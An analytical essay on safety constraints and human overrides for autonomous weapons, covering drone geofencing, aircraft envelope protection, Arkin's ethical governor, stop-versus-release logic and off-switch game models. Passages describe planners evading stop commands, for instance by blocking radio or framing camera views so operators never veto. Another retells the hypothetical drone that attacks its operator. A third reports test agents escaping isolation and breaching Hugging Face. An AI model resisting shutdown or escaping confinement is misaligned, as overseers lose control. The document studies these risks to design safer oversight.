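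The operator pushes the stick forward and commands 80 m/s toward the boundary. At 200 m from the boundary, the limit is 100 m/s, so the drone flies at 80 m/s. At 100 m, the limit is 50 m/s, so the software reduces the drone's speed to 50 m/s. At 40 m, the limit is 20 m/s. If the operator keeps pushing, the remaining distance halves about every 1.4 seconds, and in theory the drone never reaches the boundary. The software does not limit speed along the boundary or away from it, so the operator keeps most of the control.

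The factor of 0.5 is a design choice, and it would be a poor one for many drones. To follow the rule, the drone has to brake at 0.5 times its current speed, which at 50 m/s means 25 m/s², about 2.5 times the acceleration of gravity. A drone that can brake at only 5 m/s² would overshoot. If that drone has a top speed of 80 m/s, the factor can be at most 0.0625 per second, and the software has to start slowing it at least 1,280 m from the boundary. Wind and position errors require a further margin.

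If a shot would violate a constraint, the safer design would refuse it and suggest an alternative, which the operator would have to approve as a new attack. Software could instead change the shot itself by moving the aim point out of the hospital zone or choosing a smaller munition, much as the governor searches for a release position. But the operator approved a strike on a mortar in one place, and a munition that lands 40 m away may kill people whom nobody considered.

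### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airliners have used both refusal and resistance for decades. In normal operation, an Airbus flight computer does not let the pilot exceed certain limits on bank angle and load, however hard the pilot pulls. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near a limit and warnings sound, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. Aviation Today (1999) describes the pilots' side of the dispute over hard limits. A pilot about to hit a mountain may want to pull more than the usual 2.5 g, even at some risk to the airframe, because, as Captain Ron Rogers of the Air Line Pilots Association said, hitting the terrain would damage it more.

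Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) reports that the newest generations of airliners with such protection have 89% fewer accidents from loss of control in flight. The figure comes from a manufacturer, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. It also does little to show whether hard limits are safer than soft ones, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777, which has soft limits, among the protected types.

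Even the hard limits, which survive any single failure, can disappear after several, and a crew can get past them by switching the flight computer to a different mode. On a Boeing, the pilot gets past a limit by pulling harder on the same controls, so a frightened pilot might do it without thinking. Changing modes requires a separate action, which seems the better model for a weapon because a waiver should be deliberate.

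The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes the controls from the pilot for a few seconds to avoid a crash. It compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how, if the system predicts a crash, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The system works even if the pilot is unconscious, and a pilot who is awake can override it.

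*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Elsewhere AFRL attributes about half of all F-16 losses, and 75% of pilot deaths, to ground collisions. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). The count of saves shows that a firm constraint and an override can exist in the same aircraft, but not whether the override helps or harms.

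Part of the system's success probably comes from a design requirement, listed by Air Combat Command, that it activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The problem is also unusually simple, because the terrain doesn't move and the pilot, like the turret gunner, wants the protection.

### DJI's move from blocking to warning

DJI is a rare example of a company that loosened a constraint on a large number of drones. It introduced geofencing in 2013, using satellite positions to keep its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025, it changed its no-fly zones in the United States to "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but they can fly on (DJI, 2025). It had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

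DJI said the change followed a principle promoted by the FAA and other regulators, that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight. It also said the change would spare authorised pilots needless delays. Under the old system, pilots with instant FAA approval could still have to wait while DJI reviewed their applications by hand, and some of these pilots were working for public safety agencies in emergencies. Brendan Schulman had said years earlier, while at DJI, that strict geofencing was the wrong approach in most cases. Yet IDGA's *DJI removes key flight restriction software in US* reports that after leaving the company he criticised the 2025 change, warning of a "potentially enormous impact". He was especially concerned about pilots who do not know the airspace rules.

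Reported drone sightings near American airports do not show a lasting rise. The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025) gives 327 reports for the first quarter of 2024 and 411 for the first quarter of 2025, when the change took effect. The number fell to 320 in the first quarter of 2026 (Magill, 2026, *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*). The second quarter, which is usually busier, had 617 reports in 2025 and 601 in 2026.

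This is poor evidence either way. Investigators cannot confirm many of the sightings, and the totals do not separate DJI's drones from others. The rise in early 2025 also followed a wave of public alarm about mysterious drones over New Jersey. At most, the totals show that no disaster large enough to appear in them followed.

Auto GCAS and DJI's geofence both depend on position and a map, but only Auto GCAS kept its firm response. Auto GCAS has to determine whether the aircraft will hit the ground, and it can do that from its terrain map. DJI's map could not show whether a pilot had permission to fly. The hospital zone falls somewhere in between, because the map shows where the hospital is but not whether someone is firing a mortar from its car park.

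A warning also suits cases where the authorities can deal with violations afterwards. American drones have to broadcast an identifying signal, so the police have some chance of finding a pilot who ignores the alert. A warning is less suited to preventing a strike on a hospital, because finding the operator afterwards does not help the patients.

### Keeping the check separate

The firing cut-out is separate from the mechanism that moves the gun, and a crew can test it outside battle. The constraints on an AI weapon could also be separate and testable. Galliott and Scholz note that deep-learning systems cannot easily track their own reasoning, which makes them hard to question and supervise. Arkin and colleagues write their constraints as explicit rules that a person can inspect, and do not let the rules change during a mission.

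Suppose instead that a general-purpose AI model plans the patrol drone's attacks, and an engineer just tells it to avoid the hospital. That instruction is only one influence on the model's output, which is hard to predict, and the model might fail to follow it in an unusual situation. A separate check uses the aim point and the map to approve or reject each shot, regardless of why the model proposed it. Testers can give the check thousands of aim points on both sides of the boundary and count its errors.

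Oktenli would add tests under attack, in which testers disturb the weapon's navigation and sensors while plotting, moment by moment, what it has permission to do. They would check whether permission ends on time and whether it returns too early. He notes that the Pentagon's test manual already calls for trials against electronic attack and misleading inputs, but does not yet explicitly call for measuring permission over time.

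The separate check works under manual control only if the operator's commands also pass through it. If the operator's trigger connects directly to the weapon, taking the controls lifts every constraint at once, even if nobody intended it. A separate check also helps less with constraints that depend on recognition. A check for surrender would probably need its own trained classifier, so testers could measure how often it fails but could not read its rule as they can read a map.

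## Overrides that stop a weapon and overrides that release it

An operator can overrule a patrol drone's software in two ways. A stop override prevents the drone from firing when its software would allow the shot, and a release override lets it fire when the software forbids it. The two carry different risks. If the operator wrongly stops a shot at a real mortar crew, the crew may go on to kill townspeople, although the operator can usually order the shot again. A wrong release can kill the people the software's restriction protected, and nobody can call the munition back.

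The case for making a weapon easier to stop than to release also affects how many people should have to agree to each. Suppose each of two officers notices 90% of the shots that ought to be stopped, and their mistakes are independent. If either can stop a shot, they catch 99%, but if both have to agree, they catch only 81%. For releases, requiring both to agree is safer. If each officer would approve 10% of the releases they ought to refuse, again independently, requiring both approvals lets 1% through, while accepting either one lets 19% through. Two officers looking at the same video will often make the same mistake, so a second person probably helps less than these figures suggest.

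Stops can fail because nobody presses the button or because somebody presses it without cause. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates both failures with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. Stopping an escalator without cause can also injure its riders.

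People are more reluctant to press a stop button if it causes a costly interruption and a slow restart, according to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026). The patrol drone's stop should therefore block firing and leave the autopilot, camera and radio running. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires a stop to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", and a drone that cut its motors over a town would not meet that standard.

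### One press to stop, two keys to release

Arkin's design for the ethical governor treats an override that stops the weapon very differently from one that releases it. A single operator can stop the weapon immediately from the console. The screen lists the mission obligations that the operator is neglecting, but the operator does not have to read them first. Arkin described this override to Communications of the ACM as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it".

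A release takes much longer. Arkin and colleagues require the following:

- The software shows the operator every constraint that the shot would break and explains why, with expert opinion on similar cases if there is any. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the relevant law of war.
- The operator ticks off each violated constraint separately, so lifting one does not lift the rest.
- Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, each send a coded authorisation.
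- The software automatically notifies higher authority, which reviews the override afterwards.

To fire on the mortar crew in the hospital car park, the operator would have to acknowledge the protected zone and then persuade a superior to send the second code. If that takes two minutes, the crew may have left. The design allows for this because the delay gives both people time to notice a stretcher.

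The requirement for two codes adapts a rule from the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). In the adapted version, the weapon must receive two different valid messages, in the right order, from two authorised sources. Neither message may originate on the weapon's platform, so a faulty drone cannot supply either message itself. When the guide appeared, a review of more than 115 policy documents found that neither the department nor the individual services had a policy covering the original rule.

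Who counts as an authorised source matters because the 2007 guide allows the entity that commands an unmanned system to be a human or a machine. Under that definition, software could turn one of the two keys, and one person could release the weapon with its help. Arkin and colleagues avoid this by specifying two individuals. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which updates the older guide, reserves the term "command entity" for a human. That human can authorise a person or software to control the system and can withdraw that authorisation.

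Arkin and colleagues report no test of either override. Their feasibility experiment, in which an experimenter played the user, covered only the advice their program gives before a mission. Besides the Taliban funeral, it used a case based on video from an Apache helicopter. The crew fired on three men planting a bomb and was then told to kill the survivor. The experiment cannot show whether a real operator would read the warnings before ticking them off, or whether a superior would refuse the second key.

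### The truth table and its hazard

Arkin and colleagues summarise both overrides in a table, in which an override reverses the governor's setting.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The weapon holds fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator commands the weapon to fire against the governor's recommendation |
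| Permission to fire | No | Can fire | The weapon is obliged to fire |
| Permission to fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator cancels the permission |

In logic, this operation is called exclusive OR, and its output is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The table describes all four cases correctly as long as nothing changes, but the same override signal stops the weapon in the last row and fires it in the second. The effect of the operator's button therefore depends on what the governor has set at that moment.

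Suppose engineers built the patrol drone with one override signal that followed this table literally. The operator orders a shot at a mortar on the road beside the hospital. The governor permits it, and the software waits for the drone to level out. The operator then sees a child near the mortar and presses the button, which puts the drone in the last row, so it cannot fire. A second later a gust moves the predicted landing point into the protected zone, and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". The override signal is still on, so this change moves the drone to the second row and releases the munition, even though the operator's override and the governor's new setting were both meant to stop the shot.

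The same thing can happen if the button reverses the setting only once. The operator is 800 km away and reacts to a slightly delayed picture. If the governor changes to "do not fire" just before the operator's press reaches the drone, the press turns permission to fire back on. Either way, the shot also bypasses the two-key procedure, because the button needs no second key.

The designers probably meant the table as a summary and did not intend engineers to copy it into a circuit. In the text, Arkin and colleagues say that the stop sets the permission to false, which is safe whatever the governor does. But they also say that the override works through exclusive OR, and a programmer who followed that sentence would create the hazard.

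### A rule in which the stop always wins

The hazard disappears if the stop and the release are separate signals and the stop takes priority. The following rule is this reference's own proposal and does not come from Arkin's work:

firing allowed = fixed constraints met AND (governor permits OR valid release) AND NOT stop

A fixed constraint is one that no operator or commander can waive during the mission. Suppose the planners have fixed the outer boundary of the patrol area, so no munition may land beyond it, but have made the hospital zone a constraint that two people can lift. Whether anyone should be able to lift it is a separate question. The table shows how the rule applies to the patrol drone.

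| Situation | Fixed constraints met | Governor permits | Valid release | Stop | Firing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar on open ground | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mortar in the hospital car park | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The same mortar, and two people authorise the shot | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The operator then sees a stretcher and presses stop | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
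| Mortar on the road, the operator presses stop, and a gust moves the landing point into the zone | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mortar beyond the patrol boundary, and two people authorise the shot | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Exclusive OR gives the wrong result in the fifth row. Under the new rule, pressing stop can withdraw permission to fire but never grant it. The four inputs have sixteen combinations, so testers can check every one, and only three allow firing. Even then, the rule only permits the shot, and on the patrol drone the operator still has to order it.

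To be valid, a release should name one target and one constraint and expire after a short time. A stop should remain in force until somebody deliberately clears it. Clearing it should cancel any earlier release and any pending order to fire, so that the drone does not shoot as soon as the operator clears the stop. The 2007 guide lists aborting a weapon release, and resetting the safety locks afterwards, among the issues for designers.

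A stop command that always takes priority also gives more power to whoever can send one. An enemy who forged the command could disarm the drone.

### When a machine would accept a stop

The rule assumes that a stop command reaches the firing circuit whatever the rest of the software computes. That is easy to arrange on a simple weapon, but a more capable one might run a planner that compares actions by their expected results. The planner could find ways around the stop, such as flying behind a hill that blocks the radio signal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine of this kind would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

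The game has one robot and one human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to get the best result for the human, but it does not know for certain what the human would think of the action.

Take an action that is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. The robot's options are worth:

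- acting at once: 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm, so the −2 becomes 0. The robot loses nothing it wants by being switched off in those cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

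Human operators make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.6 × e = 0.7 − 1.3e

This is more than 0.1 as long as e is below about 0.46, so the robot should wait even for a judge who is only slightly better than a coin toss. But the limit on e falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

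| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | never better |

In the last row, waiting at best equals acting, and only if the human never errs.

A confident robot may also be mistaken. Suppose it puts the probability that acting is right at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.7, and the operator errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 0.85 and waiting 0.845, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 0.1 and waiting 0.57. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, while one that is too uncertain will be of little use. The risk of overconfidence is serious for a weapon, because a classifier that mistakes a stretcher for a mortar may do so with high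 confidence.

A constant error rate is a crude assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err less often when more is at stake. With the model's error parameter set to 1, the human blocks the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 0.44. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot learn the human's preferences from a series of choices. Their human picks almost at random between options that seem nearly equal. They also find that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

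This result is less reassuring when the human and the machine have different information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an assistant is about to run code that deletes files. Only the human knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. A mismatch is annoying with the older code but crashes the computer with the newer code. If the assistant always asks first, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The human reasons perfectly in both cases, but an assistant that always asks makes no use of what it knows about the code. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant ask less often.

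A drone with a thermal camera may likewise have information its operator lacks. One drawback of requiring it to obey every stop command is that it will give up some good shots.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to repeated decisions and has the machine learn from rewards when to act and when to ask. This could spare an operator many needless questions. But a weapon trained this way might fail to ask in the unusual situation where the operator most needs it to.

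These models describe when a calculating machine would choose to accept a stop. They are a poor reason to let a weapon make that choice, because its calculation depends on the same estimates the operator is trying to correct. It is safer to put the stop where the planner cannot change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator recommending that kill switches for AI agents run on a separate system that the agents cannot tamper with.

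A separate stop switch works only if the operator is willing to press it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a machine that treats its goal as settled and places no value on being corrected has a reason to make a human veto less likely. It could do this without harming anyone or touching the switch. For example, a planner on the patrol drone could choose camera angles that make every target look legitimate, so that the operator would still have the stop button but never use it. Clark's argument assumes a machine that consistently maximises expected results, and he accepts that people dispute how far real systems fit his description. For a machine that is unsure of its goal, he reaches much the same conclusion as the off-switch game, under similar conditions.

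### The drone that never attacked its operator

Many people came across this problem in 2023 through a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. In his story, a drone trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites killed its operator because the operator sometimes ordered it not to strike. When its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

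None of this happened, even in a simulation. The idea came from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the story was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton said he had misspoken, and added that the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how weapons behave, but it illustrates the off-switch game. The imagined drone earns points for destroying missile sites and none for obeying, so its planner treats the operator's "no" as an obstacle, not as information about whether the strike is a good idea. Forbidding the drone to kill the operator blocks only one of the ways around the "no". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) uses a similar invented case, in which commanders try to recall a unit but the system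 keeps fighting because the recall conflicts with its order to "defend at all costs".

There is some evidence that capable software can get past limits people set for it. Perez recounts how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of their hacking skills found a way to communicate although they were meant to be isolated. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, and escaping confinement is different from refusing an order to stop. The episode supports keeping the stop control out of the planner's reach, but it does not show that any weapon would resist being stopped.

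### A ship's gun in the last seconds

Defending a warship against incoming missiles is the hardest case for a stop command that always takes priority. Arkin and colleagues list the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, among the weapons that already use lethal force autonomously to some degree. If a missile approaches at 300 m/s and the gun can start hitting it at 2 km, the gun has less than seven seconds to stop it. If an operator took three seconds to approve the engagement, the missile would come 900 m closer.

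The off-switch game assumes that waiting for the human loses nothing. In the earlier example, waiting for a perfect judge was worth 0.6 more than acting at once, so acting at once would be better if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 0.6. The gun should therefore not wait for permission, but it can still accept an order to stop. Arkin and colleagues refer to this arrangement, which puts a human on the loop, as "command by negation".

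Even so, wrongly stopping the weapon could sink the ship. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car. An officer can reason far better than a toddler, but may not have time to when there are only seven seconds to decide.

Whether the stop button saves lives overall depends heavily on what else is in the sky. Suppose, using invented figures, that 99% of the objects the gun is about to engage are missiles, each of which would kill a crew of 200 if the gun held fire, and 1% are friendly helicopters carrying five people. An officer who stopped the gun for every helicopter would save an average of 0.05 lives per engagement. Stopping it for every missile would lose an average of 198, so the button does more harm than good if the officer wrongly stops the gun for more than about one missile in 4,000.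 If the 1% are airliners carrying 300 people, the limit rises to about one in 66.

The calculation leaves out faults in the gun. The gun might keep firing after it has destroyed the missile, or swing towards an escort ship, and an officer needs the stop button for these faults too. The calculation also starts after somebody has switched the gun to automatic. In a busy strait in peacetime, where almost every radar contact is harmless, the captain can keep the gun from firing by itself and has minutes to make that decision. Under the 2021 guide, the captain can also withdraw the authorisation later.

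Designers can reduce accidental stops by putting a guard over the button and by not asking the officer to review every engagement. They could also build a gun that ignores stops in the last seconds, which might save more ships on average. But they would then have to show that the gun identifies its targets correctly in the cases where a trained officer thinks it is wrong. Those cases are rare, so it would be hard to collect enough of them for a test.

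## Whether an override to fire should exist

A firing rule that gives the stop priority still lets two people release a shot that the governor has blocked. If designers left out that release, every constraint on the patrol drone would be fixed for the whole mission. The drone could not then fire on the mortar crew in the hospital car park, whatever the operator had seen.

An operator might want a release because the software is blocking a lawful shot with a constraint that doesn't fit the facts. An operator might also accept that the shot breaks the rules but want to take it anyway, because holding fire would be worse. The car park could be an example of either, because a hospital can lose its legal protection when fighters attack from it, normally after they ignore a warning. Most practical arguments for a release concern mistaken software, while the argument that Arkin borrows from Walzer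 concerns deliberate exceptions to the rules.

### The case for a release

The case for an override to fire rests on the premises that software misclassifies things, commanders have information that sensors do not provide, troops may die while a weapon's software prevents it from firing, and people should be in command.

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, and Carolyn Sharp, a law student, defend much of this in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*. They expect states to field weapons that attack without human input, because a state whose survival depends on such weapons will use them. They assume these states will first confirm that the weapons can comply with the laws of war. Even so, they want a command path that lets a person "reenter" the decision in the rare case where the data leave out something important.

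Jensen and Sharp's example of a machine's mistake comes from the Cold War, when Soviet computers showed incoming missiles and rated the data highly reliable. The officer on duty declined to report an attack, and there turned out to be no missiles. This is good evidence that a person can catch such an error, but the officer helped to prevent a launch, so it supports a stop override. Jensen and Sharp give no example of someone who saved lives by making a weapon fire after its software had blocked it.

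Software can wrongly block an attack, for instance by misclassifying a painted advertisement as a red cross. One reply is that people should correct the mistake and leave the constraint alone. If the hospital moved at noon, a planner can move the zone on the map, and others can check whether the hospital moved. But if a lone operator can redraw the map in the middle of an attack, the correction has the same effect as an override to fire. Some mistakes also can't be corrected by editing the map. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that largely supports Arkin's approach, accepts the objection that nobody can write a rule for every contingency.

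The essay proposes training machines to form moral habits, much as children do, and adding these habits to Arkin's rules. Arkin objects that people could not reliably predict what such a machine would do or get a proper justification from it. The essay replies that humans are also unpredictable and often make up their reasons afterwards. That may be true, but people can question a soldier and remove him from duty before his next mission, whereas thousands of drones could share one bad habit. A weapon that learned when to make exceptions would also have a release override that worked without a human.

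Commanders may know that the hospital's staff evacuated it that morning, or that the mortar crew is about to shell a school. The drone cannot verify either claim. But commanders also hold false beliefs, and a check they can override whenever they think they are right cannot catch their mistakes. Jensen and Sharp worry about the opposite failure, in which people defer to a usually accurate machine even when it is wrong and they are right, so they want states to emphasise that intervening can be desirable. This seems sensible when the operator is stopping an attack, but an army that taught its operators to distrust the machine's refusals to fire would probably get more good strikes and more bad ones.

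The danger to troops is the most urgent of the four premises. If the mortar is shelling a platoon, more soldiers may die each minute the drone refuses to fire. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot needs no right of self-defence, because it can put civilians' lives above its own existence, but that it may still defend soldiers under attack. A refusal that endangers only the drone is therefore no reason for a release. When people are in danger, the best argument against a release is that they often have other options, such as smoke, artillery or moving out of range, though sometimes they have only the drone.

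Jensen and Sharp point out that commanders are liable for violations they direct, and argue that nobody can hold them responsible for an errant weapon they were unable to control. No responsible commander, they write, wants a weapon that he or she cannot control or at least "turn off". But a stop override lets the commander turn it off. A commander whose drone refuses to fire is much like one whose gun has jammed, and nobody would blame either for an attack the weapon did not carry out. The officers who set the constraint are commanders too. The premise shows that some person should be able to change the constraint at some point, but not that the operator should have that power during an attack.

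### Supreme emergency

From Walzer, Arkin and colleagues take four attitudes an army might have to the laws of war:

- It ignores them when a calculation of costs and benefits favours doing so.
- It lets them erode because its cause seems urgent, discounting the enemy's rights and inflating those of its own side.
- It obeys them whatever the consequences.
- It breaks them, but only in the face of an imminent catastrophe.

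They want the robot to obey whatever the consequences, and leave any exception to humans. An earlier writer, Perri 6, had assumed that machines might themselves set the rules aside in certain emergencies.

Walzer calls the exception a supreme emergency, and it requires a danger that is both close and extraordinary. His best-known example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it stood almost alone against the Nazis, though he thought the justification had ended long before the bombing reached its height. A mortar crew that may kill a dozen townspeople is a terrible threat, but one too common in war to meet this standard.

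Walzer's argument could therefore give a head of government a reason to want a release, but it gives a drone operator almost none. Arkin and colleagues partly recognise this, since they reserve the decision for "a human commander or statesman". But in their design, the two people who hold the codes rank far below anyone likely to make decisions on which a nation's survival depends.

It is hard to construct a case in which a nation's survival depends on one shot from a patrol drone. A country in mortal danger has other weapons, and it can load different constraints before the next flight. A defender of the release button could answer that a catastrophe may arrive when the radio to headquarters is dead, and that a fixed constraint would then make it physically impossible to act on Walzer's exception. But if every console had the button, people whose cause merely felt urgent would use it much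 more often than people in a real emergency, and this is the erosion Walzer was worried about.

### The battle short switch

Armed forces already build switches that disable protection in combat. The naval term is "battle short", after the practice of bridging a fuse before a fight so that it could not blow and cut the power. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, from a training manual for electronics technicians, describes a switch, usually used only under battle conditions, that keeps a computer running when it would otherwise lose power from overheating. Some of these computers also have a horn that warns of the heat. Generators can have the same kind of switch, and *TM 9-6115-668-13*, a technical manual, describes one in the control cabinet with a light that comes on while the mode is active.

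The reasoning resembles the argument about troops under fire. It is better to lose an overheated computer than to lose the ship because the computer protected itself. The switch is also a good model in some respects, because the crew has to operate it deliberately and the light or horn reminds them of the danger.

Battle short is a poor model in two other respects. It mainly risks the force's own equipment, and perhaps its own crew, for their own mission, while the hospital zone protects patients who gain nothing from the shot and have no say in it. Battle short also bypasses a protection for as long as the switch is on. On the patrol drone, that would lift the zone for every later target as well as the mortar. The precedent fits constraints that protect the drone itself, such as a limit on motor temperature, because an operator could reasonably burn out a motor to save a platoon.

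### The case against a release

An override to fire could let people commit atrocities that the software is meant to prevent. According to the Dakota Digital Academy essay, Arkin bases his low opinion of human soldiers mainly on a survey conducted by the US Army's Surgeon General during the Iraq War and published in 2006. The survey covered war crimes that American troops admitted, others that they saw but did not report, and their ignorance of what counts as a war crime. The essay calls the results staggering but gives no figures. A robot feels no fear, fatigue or anger over a friend's death and can hold fire when in doubt, whereas an override returns the decision to a person who may be frightened or angry.

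The reply is that a remote operator differs from the soldiers in that survey because nobody is shooting at the operator, who may have watched the people on the screen for hours. The essay itself says that drone operators often get to know their targets far better than artillery officers do, and links this to their high reported rates of combat stress. This could make an operator more careful or simply more exhausted.

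The essay's main example is Kunduz in Afghanistan, where American forces attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in October 2015. According to the essay, a drone built to Arkin's design would have had the hospital's coordinates and would not have fired, although "a human might have overridden that decision". However, the US military's investigation concluded that the aircrew had mistaken the hospital for another building. If so, a refusal that identified the target as a hospital might have stopped them, even if they could override it. Kunduz is therefore strong evidence for having the constraint, but weaker evidence for preventing operators from overriding it.

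The Apache crew in Arkin's other scenario knew that the man they were told to kill was wounded. A warning would have given them no new information, although it might have made them think about the consequences. A fixed constraint is most valuable in cases like this, where people understand what they are doing and intend to do it anyway. But the software would have to recognise that the man is wounded.

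Another objection is that operators will use the release when their judgement is worst, because they will be short of time and perhaps watching friends die. But those are also the moments when a wrong refusal does the most damage. The objection is decisive only if pressure ruins people's ability to tell wrong refusals from right ones, which experiments could test.

A constraint cannot protect anyone from deliberate misuse by the person who can waive it, though it still restrains everyone else and catches that person's honest mistakes. It therefore matters a great deal who that person is.

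Arkin and colleagues designed an override to fire in detail, then suggested that it "may be wise to omit it entirely" so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. They say that the system then "can only err on the side of not firing". That claim goes too far, because a governor that fails to detect a hospital will permit the attack with or without an override. Omitting the override removes one source of unlawful attacks, but it also prevents operators from carrying out lawful attacks that the governor wrongly blocks.

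In practice, armies may not keep a constraint they cannot waive. DJI gave up its firm no-fly zones in the United States partly because they delayed authorised pilots. If a commander finds that the hospital zone blocks good shots and nobody can lift it, the planners may stop loading it onto drones. The hospital would then have less protection than under a zone that two people could lift on the record. This is a good reason to have someone outside the unit decide which zones a drone must carry.

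### Orders against a country's own people

In the cases so far, the person who wants to fire is fighting an enemy, but a leader might also order an attack on political opponents or a crowd of protesters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. It warns that replacing people with "AI henchmen", software that serves its principal without regard for the law, would weaken this safeguard.

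They illustrate the danger with an invented story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her rival. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, so they take over the bus and steer it off the bridge. Humans in their place would have had a duty to disobey. The threat of punishment might not deter the president either, because she would be immune from prosecution under one heavily contested reading of a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

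O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in high-stakes government work to refuse illegal orders by design. They compare such an agent with a human employee, who must be loyal to an employer but has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before giving agents power, governments should verify that they will obey the law "even when instructed not to." A release override is a way to give that instruction. Arkin and colleagues likewise give an "unequivocal yes" when asking whether a lethal robot may refuse an unethical order, but their override would let an operator overrule the refusal, which would then only delay the order.

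The patrol drone still has a human operator who can refuse, but how much protection this gives depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose a plot needs 100 pilots and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If five operators can control the same number of drones, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real pilots would influence one another, and a plot could survive a few refusals, so the first figure is too low. Even so, the fewer people an attack requires, the more it matters which orders the software rejects.

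It is unclear what a drone could check, though. The agents that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind can read statutes and consult lawyers, while the patrol drone compares a point with a map. Its planners could forbid all shots inside the country's borders, but an army repelling an invasion, like Ukraine's, has to fire within its own territory, so a fixed ban would make the drones useless against the invader. A ban that the leader can waive would offer no protection from the leader. One solution is to require a court or the legislature to approve any change to the ban before a mission.

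A leader could also order engineers to replace the software. Fixing a constraint for the length of a mission doesn't prevent that, but it means the plot needs engineers, time and access to every drone, and any of the engineers can refuse or tell a journalist. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that their agents may occasionally break the law, and that perfect enforcement of the law is undesirable anyway.

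### A thousand ordered attacks

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Operators order 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are unlawful. The constraint blocks 18 of the unlawful attacks, but it also blocks 49 of the 980 lawful ones, so 49 of its 67 refusals, or 73%, are wrong. Most refusals are wrong even though the constraint catches 90% of unlawful attacks and passes 95% of lawful ones, because lawful attacks are so much more common.

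Without an override, 49 lawful attacks stay blocked and 2 unlawful ones go ahead. If operators can override the machine's refusals, and they override 90% of the wrong ones and half of the right ones, about 5 lawful attacks stay blocked and 11 unlawful ones go ahead.

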